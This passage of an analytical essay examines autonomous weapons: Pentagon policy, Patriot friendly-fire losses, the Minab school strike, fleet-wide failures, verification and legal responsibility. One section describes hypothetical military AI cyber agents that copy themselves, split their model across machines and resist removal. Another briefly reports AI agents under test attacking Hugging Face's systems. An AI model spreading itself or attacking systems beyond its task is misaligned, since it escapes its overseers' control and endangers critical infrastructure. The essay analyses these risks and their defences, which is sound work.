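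The Pentagon's announced policy may not be a complete guide to its rules, because it sometimes changes them quietly. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the new doctrine envisions systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. The doctrine also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

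Weapons that shoot down drones can now reach troops faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that under a memo Hegseth signed on September 28, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials will give interim approval if testing points to a low or manageable risk, and one service may not repeat another's safety review unless something important has changed. These changes have good reasons behind them, since a base without interceptors is also unsafe and identical reviews waste time. But if every service relies on one review, a mistake in it affects them all.

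Congress has limited control over these safeguards. The executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without congressional approval, according to a warning quoted in Small Wars Journal. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put rules on human judgement into law, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A separate provision, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, requires the Secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it is expected to last. Troops might already have used the weapon in battle by then.

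In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego also warns that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians. The host country might then close its bases to American forces, which could help the enemy more than destroying the weapon would.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

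The best-documented failures of a highly automated American weapon happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involved the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects and, in automatic mode, can fire unless an operator stops it.

On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found several causes:

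- The computer's criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world, when much tighter criteria would have been enough for Iraq's.
- The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.
- The crew had trained to react quickly to general threats, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

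About a day later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a Patriot radar tracking his aircraft fired a missile at the battery. It hit the radar but injured nobody. On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers, which were on standby, to be ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

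The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification equipment, poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust its software. The Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Like a program that looks for a few military vehicles on a mostly civilian road, the Patriot had to pick out rare targets among thousands of non-targets.

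These losses are evidence that an institution's safeguards are not enough. The Patriot had trained crews and years of testing, yet the second fatal shootdown came ten days after the first. The 2003 losses also show an advantage of state control, because the British and American governments investigated and published at least part of what they found. Directive 3000.09, written nine years later, deals with several of the same weaknesses, including confusing controls and unrealistic tests. But it would probably exempt a supervised Patriot defending a base against missiles from senior approval.

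### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab. NDTV reports that an estimated 120 children were killed. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) puts the total death toll at more than 170, almost all of them children and teachers.

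The Pentagon opened an investigation. In March *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported the investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers had reportedly set the target's coordinates using outdated intelligence that showed the school building as part of the base, as it had once been. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a preliminary inquiry by the military that carried out the strike.

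None of this shows that AI had a role in the strike. Getto suggests that the school may be an example of AI misidentifying a target, but offers no evidence. According to press reports cited by Hiebert, American forces in Iran used Claude, through a larger command system called Maven, to assess intelligence and plan strikes. This gives the suspicion some basis but does not link AI to this target. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but that does not rule out AI having recommended or prioritised some of them.

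If outdated intelligence was the cause, Directive 3000.09 would have done little to prevent the strike. A missile sent to fixed coordinates isn't an autonomous weapon, and the directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. AI could make such mistakes more common by turning an old database into a long target list within minutes. It could also make them rarer by comparing each entry with recent satellite pictures and flagging a building that has become a school. The outcome depends on whether officers use the time they save to check the list or to attack more targets.

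### When one fault reaches every weapon

The Patriot accidents involved one battery at a time. A centrally run arsenal can also suffer a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many weapons at once. The planned size of the American arsenal makes that risk more serious. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Hegseth wants to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. He also plans to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026) sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). One command could enforce the same good tests everywhere. It might also be tempted to buy the same operating software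 for all its weapons, because that is cheaper and makes them easier to use together.

An earlier Patriot fault shows how a single program can fail in many places. In 1991 the system's computers counted time in tenths of a second, using a rounded value for each tenth. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second per count, so after 100 hours it reached a third of a second, in which a Scud missile travels more than 500 metres. On February 25, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that had been running for about 100 hours looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Other batteries had the same flaw but had not run for as long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

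A faulty update can do damage quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. An army can reduce this risk by updating a few hundred drones first and waiting before updating the rest. But if the enemy has just found a way to jam the whole fleet, the army can't wait long, and a short trial wouldn't reveal a fault that takes 100 hours to appear.

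A compromised command network is worse than an accident because the intruder chooses when to act and what to command. Someone who can send properly signed commands could ground the fleet during an invasion or change what it attacks. Locks on each drone won't help, because the drone would treat those commands as valid. The army could limit the damage by giving each group of drones a separate key. If 300,000 drones were divided into 30 equal groups, one stolen key would expose only 10,000 of them, but a commander would find it harder to use the groups together.

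Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows the risk of depending on a single communications supplier. On July 24, 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX said the cause was a failure in the internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service went down along the entire front and that some missions went ahead without live video.

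The supplier can also withhold the service. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Later that month, according to a 2025 Reuters report, he ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance, leaving some troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. SpaceX has since used similar powers in Ukraine's favour by cutting off unregistered terminals that Russian forces were using.

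The White House memorandum addresses this danger by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American missions depend on. Agencies may do this through contracts "or other means", but an army also needs a second network, because a contract can't restore a lost signal.

A remotely piloted drone that loses its link usually crashes, hovers or flies home. An autonomous weapon can continue its attack without a link. This is useful against jamming, but it also means that during an outage nobody can call the weapon off, even if the target turns out to be a school.

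### Software weapons that spread

A drone whose owner loses control of it will eventually run out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI programs that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help have no such limit.

In their example, a government tells the program to disrupt an election in another country. One part of the program searches for the electoral commission's computers. Others find a weakness, write code to exploit it and break in, while a planning module directs the work. Stolen documents show that officials will print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so the program wipes the servers and backups the day before the printing.

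The government could lose control if the program copied itself to other computers. Its designers might build this in so that the weapon would survive a counterattack, or its planning module might make extra copies because they help complete the task. The program could also split its AI model into pieces, store each piece on several machines and replace any pieces that defenders removed. To stop it, the government would have to find every copy in a network of billions of devices. A thief or an unreliable ally might also release the program, or it might escape during development.

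Dubber and Lazar expect governments to take these risks because threatening another country's power, water and fuel supplies is a useful form of coercion. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a program that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders. Both reasons encourage governments to deploy such programs before testing them properly.

They acknowledge that in 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon. AI tools could already do most stages of an attack separately, but the planning needed to link those stages was still unreliable. They answer possible doubts about how AI agents handle unfamiliar situations by arguing that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because traffic follows published formats. They also point out that two fairly simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion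 in damage in 2017. They think a large AI model could copy itself without being noticed quickly, since thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without prompt detection. They doubt that a ban would work, because a state can't show inspectors its secret routes into other computers without making those routes useless.

NotPetya is good evidence that a state can lose control of what it releases. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. It also used a stolen American tool, so the United States had lost control of part of it too. NotPetya is weaker evidence that a state could release a weapon nobody can remove, because it did most of its damage quickly and companies then rebuilt their systems. A large AI model would also run slowly if its pieces had to communicate over ordinary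 internet connections. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge this problem but expect engineers to solve it within a few years.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is only indirect evidence about military weapons, because the agents belonged to a company and were being tested, and the attack didn't show that such agents could spread across the internet and survive efforts to remove them.

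Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous cyber tools, so a program like this wouldn't need the senior approval that an armed drone needs. Dubber and Lazar have more confidence in limiting the damage. They want governments to guard the programs closely, separate the networks that run power and water, and keep manual controls and paper records. These measures would also help against ordinary hackers, so they make sense even if the most alarming version of the argument is wrong.

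### State and private holders compared

The comparison below uses the American military because its rules are public. Private holders range from electricity companies to cartels, so the entries for them describe what an owner has to do by default.

| Measure | US military | Private holders |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Before development and before fielding | No equivalent for an individual owner |
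| Testing | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Depends on the manufacturer and the owner |
| Approval | Senior officials, with exemptions and waivers | Usually the owner; in the US, the aviation regulator for armed flights |
| Training | Certified operators | Depends on the owner |
| Shutdown | Operator controls and limits on time and area | Depends on the product |
| Known accidents | Some detailed inquiries, but no public totals | Scattered reports |
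| Largest single failure | Potentially the whole arsenal | One owner's weapons, unless owners share software |

The military does better on every procedure in the table, but worse on the size of the largest failure. Its advantage may also be smaller in practice, because outsiders can't see how often officials use the exemptions and waivers. The procedures mainly prevent accidents and would do little to stop a government that wanted to attack civilians.

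Other governments may well have weaker safeguards than the United States. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest international summit on responsible military AI signed its declaration, which aimed to put earlier principles into practice. China, Russia, Israel and the United States all declined.

The most important figures are missing. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon has repeatedly refused to say which weapons have gone through its review, so the public can't tell whether officials have ever rejected one. No public count exists of how often autonomous weapons fire or hit unintended targets. Data on private holders are even scarcer, since very few people legally own such weapons and criminals don't report their accidents. Without these figures, nobody can measure p, the yearly chance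 of misuse in the many-holders formula, for states or private holders. Ukraine could provide the fairest test, because its army and its private air-defence crews face the same drones under the same air force, but it would have to publish the accident rates of both.

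## Whether anyone can verify who controls a distributed weapon

Published accident rates, treaties and licences would help only if outsiders could check them. Verification means checking whether a party's weapons and conduct match its claims. Someone checking an autonomous weapon needs to know whether it can select and attack targets by itself, who possesses it, and who can command it or change its software. A method that establishes one of these facts may not establish the others.

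These facts also matter for different purposes. A ban on weapons that target people depends on knowing what a weapon can do, and a licensing scheme for private owners depends on knowing who has one. A government that has lost a fuel depot to an unmarked drone mostly wants to know who gave the order.

### What inspectors can learn from hardware

Suppose an inspector opens a quadcopter in an army depot and finds a camera, a radio, a small computer and a bracket for explosives. The serial number matches the army's inventory, so she knows who possesses it. But she can't tell from the parts whether a person or software would control it, because the same parts would suit a piloted drone or an autonomous one. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warned that converting one into the other "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

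Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject software inspections as far too intrusive, and notes that an army could load a different version soon after passing one. Inspectors also can't treat every later update as cheating. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that target-recognition programs need continuous updates with real data because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage.

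*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Nuclear inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

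Inspectors can still rule some things out by examining a drone's hardware. A drone with no camera or other suitable sensor can't recognise a lorry, and one with no radio or cable can't be piloted after launch. Russell's proposal to leave out any connection between the processor and the firing circuit would also give inspectors something physical to check. But inspectors couldn't learn from these checks who commands the drone. It could sit in the army's depot while a contractor abroad holds the key that authorises its updates.

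### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed public attempt to establish from wreckage whether a weapon was autonomous followed the petrol-station strike in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The Russian drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, describes how Ukrainian officers and specialists concluded that software had chosen the target.

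The drone, a Molniya, was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a signal. Wreckage of this type of drone had a video camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, so nobody appeared to be steering by radio. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route.

Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can analyse video and costs a few hundred dollars. A drone can also use this computer to stay on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so finding one didn't prove that the software chose targets. The best evidence was in the computer's unencrypted memory, where specialists found terrain images and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. They inferred that an operator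 had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software had then looked for propane tanks.

It isn't clear whether the specialists read the memory of the drone that killed the three civilians or of another drone like it. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck the city, but adds that the newspaper's article doesn't show the fatal drone's wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the computers came from other Russian drones. The reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode.

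The code also shows only what the program could do, which leaves open what it did that day. The drone failed to get round the building next to the station, so the point of impact doesn't reveal its intended target. An operator might have chosen the target before launch by marking those particular tanks on a picture. That is less likely with a program trained on general types of object, but still possible.

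All of this evidence comes from one side in a war. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that if the findings held up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider reports the same assessment without that condition.

Autonomous target selection is still the most likely explanation, though the evidence is strong for this type of drone and weaker for this particular strike. There is also little evidence about command, including which unit launched the drone and who trained its software. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but said it couldn't trace individual devices once other companies had resold them. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes another Russian drone, the V2U, as containing an Intel wireless adapter,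 a Sony sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and Chinese motors. Officials can use such a list to enforce sanctions, but not to identify who ordered an attack.

Russia could close off the best source of evidence by encrypting the next batch. Other autonomous attacks may leave no public trace. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten Ukrainian quadcopters, sent towards the front near Bakhmut and programmed to destroy whatever they met, killed two Russian soldiers. The public learned of the attack two years later because the manufacturer confirmed it. An opinion piece in Help Net Security, *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, calls for independent investigations of such strikes. An outside laboratory would be more credible than either army, but it would need to reach the wreckage before anyone tampered with it.

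### Sealed records of each attack

A US government commission on AI concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was technically unverifiable for the time being. Altmann largely agrees about advance inspection. The proposal that he and Gubrud made is to check afterwards whether a human ordered each attack. It assumes a treaty that bans most autonomous weapons but still allows remotely operated ones, and it would work like this:

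1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A program computes a "hash" of this record, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit. A tamper-resistant "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command.
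3. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes. The army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation can ask for the record of a suspicious or randomly chosen attack, compute its hash again and compare the two.

Nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash, so a spy who stole the organisation's whole database would learn nothing useful about tactics. Altmann suggests looking more closely at attacks in which a weapon reacted too fast for a human, or in which a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control. He expects the cost to be small because armies already record their remotely piloted attacks.

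A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the program sealed it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An operator could press a button whenever the software prompted him, and the video would still appear to show a human in control. Gubrud and Altmann try to limit this by requiring the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but video can't show whether the commander actually made that judgment.

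Drones that explode on impact are harder to verify because they destroy their own glass box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes. If jamming breaks the link, though, the record will be incomplete whether or not the army is cheating. He acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating systematically.

An army could also keep unregistered drones that have no glass box, but the wreckage might expose the violation. If Russia had joined such a treaty, investigators wouldn't have needed to read any code in Zaporizhzhia, because an attack drone with a camera but no antenna or glass box would have been evidence of a violation. The method therefore works better against a treaty member whose drones the enemy can recover than against a militia that never joined.

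### Limits on size, range and numbers

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest avoiding the problem of verifying software by limiting features that inspectors can see and owners can't easily change, such as weight, range or warhead. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how intelligent they are. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because checking that a missile existed was easier than checking whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

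The number of weapons is also easier to limit than the spread of their software. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that inspectors can count and track chips and robots, while anyone can easily copy code. A limit of 5,000 drones would therefore restrict the size of an attack even if the targeting program had leaked to everyone.

Such a limit also bans harmless or useful weapons. An army that depends on piloted quadcopters won't give them up so that its neighbours can be sure it has no autonomous ones. According to Altmann, about 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft, and it is too late to ban them all. Countries could also get round a limit by converting civilian drones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask how anyone could ensure that a country doesn't quickly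 convert a large civilian fleet to military use, and have no ready answer.

Physical limits also do not determine who commands a drone. One that meets every limit on size and range may still take orders from someone other than its owner.

### Signed commands and software reports

Digital signatures are a more direct way to check where an order came from. A commander's device signs each order with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the order on the way, the check fails. Investigators can later use a log of signed orders to identify which key was used to authorise an attack.

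A digital signature on a command can't show who was holding the key. An officer might have lent the key to a colleague, had it stolen or used it under threat. A program connected to the signing device could also approve a hundred attacks with no human involved. Gubrud and Altmann would give the operator and the commander personal physical keys and require both to operate the weapon, but they admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Requiring several keys makes theft harder, unless one person holds them all.

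Signatures also work only while the drone checks them, and a skilled thief could replace the public key inside it.

Another method makes the drone report which software it is running. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) calls this remote attestation. In a typical version, the checker sends the drone a random number. A protected chip in the drone computes a hash of the installed software, signs the hash and the number together, and sends back the result. The checker compares the hash with a list of hashes of approved software. The random number stops the drone from replaying an old answer after somebody has changed the software.

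A match between the protected chip's report and the approved software shows that the drone has that software, but someone still has to know what the software does, and governments don't want to show rivals their targeting programs. A builder could also hide a second computer that controls the drone while the chip reports on a decoy.

Aarne and Petrie consider a stronger version, in which tamper-resistant hardware proves facts about a program without revealing all of it. A country could then show that its drones require a human decision before they attack. They developed the idea for data-centre chips and call its use in weapons quite speculative. They worry most that an army could swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. A chip that only reports could also stop reporting at any time. Two rivals might still keep reporting because each knows that the other would stop too,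 but that incentive doesn't apply to a militia with nothing to report.

Hardware could instead block forbidden software, but whoever wrote the chip's rules would have power over another country's weapons and might have left a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, with the device locking if their results differ. This may be acceptable in a data centre, but on a drone the extra hardware could fail in flight.

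Continuous monitoring can also cause alarm even when it works properly. Lamberth and Scharre imagine a country that updates its weapons just before a possible war, perhaps to fix a fault. The monitoring device alerts rival countries, which interpret the update as preparation to cheat.

### Registration and remote identification

Registration links a drone's serial number to its owner. Remote identification makes the drone broadcast identifying information while it flies. American rules, for example, require most registered drones to transmit an identifier, their own position and usually the position of the control station. A police officer with a receiver can find the pilot, and the aviation regulator can look up the owner.

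Registration and broadcast identifiers work well for tracing a drone to a careless neighbour or a licensed company. But an attacker can build an unregistered drone, disable the transmitter or copy somebody else's identifier. The registered owner may also have sold the drone without telling anybody.

Soldiers also have a good reason to disable the signal. In 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian troops were using DJI receivers to locate the pilots of DJI drones. An army could give its register to a treaty organisation instead of broadcasting it, but the register would be only as accurate as the army's reports of losses and sales.

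### One drone in five pairs of hands

The methods are easier to compare in a single hypothetical case. A company in country A makes piloted attack drones and sells them to the army of country B. A corrupt officer sells one to a broker, who passes it to a militia. A software firm in country C loads a program that recognises fuel tanks, so the drone no longer needs a pilot. The militia then launches it at a fuel depot in country D, on instructions from C's intelligence service. D recovers most of the wreckage.

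| Method | What D might learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the wreckage | The model, its parts and perhaps the new program | Who resold the drone and who ordered the attack |
| Sealed records | That no sealed record exists for this attack | Whether the army hid the record or had lost the drone |
| Physical limits | Whether the drone broke a limit on range or warhead | Whether it chose its own target, and for whom |
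| Signed commands | Which key authorised the launch, if the log survived | Who held the key; nothing if the firm removed the check |
| Software reports | When the drone last ran approved software | Who wrote the replacement |
| Registration | That B's army was the last lawful owner | How the drone reached the militia |
| Remote identification | Where the launch team stood, if the signal was on | Who sent the team |

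Country B looks guiltiest on this evidence, although its government knew nothing about the attack. C looks innocent because these methods trace the physical drone, and C supplied only software and instructions. It never owned the drone, and its name isn't on any part. To link C to the attack, D would need intercepted messages, payment records or a broker willing to talk.

The software reports could still help B's government clear itself. If the drone had reported every week until March and then stopped, investigators could ask who had access to it that month. B would also have to explain why it hadn't declared the drone missing.

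However, ordinary losses can hide deliberate transfers. If an army crashes or loses 5% of its 10,000 drones each year, a few dozen sold to a militia would be hard to notice among the 500 missing. Aarne and Petrie argue that a government can likewise let some chips "go missing" on purpose and plausibly deny it, as long as others really do go missing.

Investigators already face a simpler version of this problem with Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that specialists examined one containing a new camera and an Nvidia computer, which they thought might mean Iran had resumed sending Russia complete drones instead of parts for Russian factories. They knew who had launched the drone but were unsure who had supplied it.

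### The Abqaiq attack and doubtful attribution

Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an attack. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly stopped about half of the country's oil production. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran arms, claimed responsibility. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Saudi officials displayed wreckage and argued that the weapons had come from the north, not from Yemen, which lies to the south.

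The UN reported in December 2019 that it couldn't independently confirm that the weapons were of Iranian origin. In January 2020 a UN panel of experts concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack, although they had claimed it. By June the UN had concluded that the cruise missiles were Iranian in origin, but nine months after the attack its findings still didn't publicly establish who had given the order. The weapons probably flew to fixed points rather than choosing targets, and establishing who controlled them would have been at least as hard if they had been autonomous.

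The United States responded by imposing more sanctions and sending troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, but it didn't openly bomb Iran. Doubt about the launch was surely not the only reason, since President Trump also wanted to avoid a war. But incomplete evidence makes waiting easier for a government that is already reluctant to retaliate.

Doubtful attribution weakens deterrence by punishment because an attacker may expect to escape blame. It can also weaken deterrence because a government that expects to be blamed for someone else's attack has less reason to hold back. Suppose that a government would gain 20 units from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation. If the victim has a 50% chance of identifying and punishing it, its expected loss from retaliation is 50, so it should hold back. Now suppose that a rival will attack the same victim if this government doesn't, and that the victim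 would then wrongly punish this government 35% of the time. Holding back now reduces the government's expected loss by only 15, from 50 to 35, which is less than the 20 it would gain by attacking.

Treaties have a similar weakness. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states, which found that states mostly kept to the laws of war because they expected the enemy to answer any violation in kind. That threat restrains a state only if the enemy can tell who broke the rules. States can also retaliate for an accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon gave up trying to spare cities. An owner with sealed records would have a strong reason to hand them over if its drone strayed.

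Defence doesn't depend on attribution. An interceptor can stop a drone whoever sent it, so countries that can't identify their attackers have more reason to spend money on interceptors and shelters than to rely on threats of retaliation.

### A few arsenals or thousands of owners

Inspectors can learn a lot about one large arsenal from a random sample. Suppose an army declares 10,000 drones and has secretly converted 5% of them. If inspectors could recognise a converted drone, testing 60 at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95), which would be enough to show that the army had cheated.

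Suppose that 10,000 private owners have one drone each, and five have converted theirs. Inspectors who check 60 owners have only about a 3% chance of finding any of the five. To have a 95% chance of catching one particular offender, they would have to visit 9,500 owners. Five converted drones would be just as hard to find in the army's arsenal, but they would matter less there, unless the army meant to give them to a proxy.

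Both calculations assume that every drone is on the list and that the owner hasn't switched the software back before the visit. Undeclared weapons are a problem for any inspector. A hidden stock of thousands needs buildings, staff and deliveries that satellites or informants may notice, but a single converted drone can be kept on a garage shelf without any of these.

To monitor many sites, the inspectors who enforce the chemical weapons ban visit declared sites, analyse samples and compare annual declarations with trade records, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). A similar scheme could cover drone manufacturers, importers and security firms. It would work badly for individual owners, because most people don't file annual declarations for their camera drones.

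States are easier to sample, but inspectors find it much harder to enter them. The chemical weapons treaty lets one member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no such inspection has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The biological weapons treaty has no formal verification, and states have violated it. Even two governments with long experience can stop cooperating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

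A private owner has less power than a state to refuse an inspection. Police can get a warrant, seize a drone and prosecute its owner, but no higher authority can force a state to open its depots to another state. A well-run country might therefore know more about its licensed security companies than about a neighbouring country's army. This advantage disappears where the government doesn't control its territory, and those places often have the most militias.

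Regulators could carry out fewer inspections by checking suppliers rather than every owner. If 10,000 owners get their updates from one manufacturer, an auditor could examine the manufacturer's software, signing keys and list of drones that have stopped reporting. This would make private ownership much easier to supervise, but any government that could pressure the manufacturer could also get a list of drone owners.

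## Who answers for harm done by distributed weapons

Finding out who launched a weapon doesn't settle who must answer for the harm it does. In the earlier example of an interceptor that hits an air ambulance, the electricity company, the manufacturer, an air force officer and the software all had some control over the drone. A court would have to decide whether anyone should go to prison and who should pay the families, and the law has a different test for each question.

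### The state

Courts usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its soldiers and officials do in their official roles, even if they disobey orders. It is also responsible for what private people do when the law empowers them to do a government's work, or when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A claimant must prove that the conduct counts as the state's and that it breached one of the state's international obligations.

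It is harder to prove that a state is responsible for a proxy's conduct than for a soldier's. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this support did not make the United States responsible for the Contras' crimes, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the crimes were committed. A government that gives a militia autonomous drones could use the same defence. It might write the target profile and send the software updates but leave every launch to the militia. A claimant could argue that a target profile is a kind of instruction, but would first have to prove what the software contained.

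Proving a breach is hard too, because killing a civilian does not by itself violate the laws of war. The claimant has to show that the attackers aimed at civilians, expected excessive harm to them, or failed to take feasible precautions. If a person picked the target, the evidence includes what that person saw and said. With an autonomous weapon, the question becomes whether anyone should have used it in that place at all, and the army holds the test results and maps needed to answer it.

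If a private owner attacks on their own initiative, the state generally answers only for its own failures, such as ignoring a known danger. But victims may find a private owner easier to sue than a state. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. A company has no such immunity, although it can go bankrupt.

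### Commanders and operators

Commanders are guilty of crimes they order, and can also be guilty of failing to control subordinates who commit crimes. To convict a commander of that failure under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes, that the commander knew or should have known about them, and that he or she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Prosecutors can't show this when the subordinate is an autonomous weapon, because a weapon has no intentions and so can't commit a crime. They would have to charge the commander with something he or she did personally, such as launching the weapon into a crowded market.

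The statute is more lenient towards civilian superiors than towards military commanders. A court can convict a general who should have known of the crimes, but to convict a company director, prosecutors must show that the director knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A director who never asked may therefore escape conviction. The stricter rule also covers anyone who effectively acts as a military commander, which might include the head of a company's air defence unit if that person actually commanded it.

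The person who launches the weapon is guilty of a war crime if they intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The ICC normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An operator who sends a drone after a radar and expects it to hit one meets neither condition if it hits civilians instead. Someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with civilians' lives is reckless. The ICC's default rule doesn't cover recklessness, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for guilt in attacks on civilians.

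Private owners usually face stricter rules. They don't have a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war, so a prosecutor can charge them with murder, or with manslaughter if they were grossly careless. The Iowa farmhouse case suggests that pleading that the machine picked the victim would often fail as a defence, since the owners there had to pay damages although neither was present when their shotgun fired.

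### The maker

Someone who sues a manufacturer usually has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Defects are hard to define in a recognition program. If a manufacturer states that its program wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, a program with that error rate is working as advertised. Engineers may also be unable to explain why a neural network matched a particular helicopter to its target profile, and the owner may have changed that profile since delivery.

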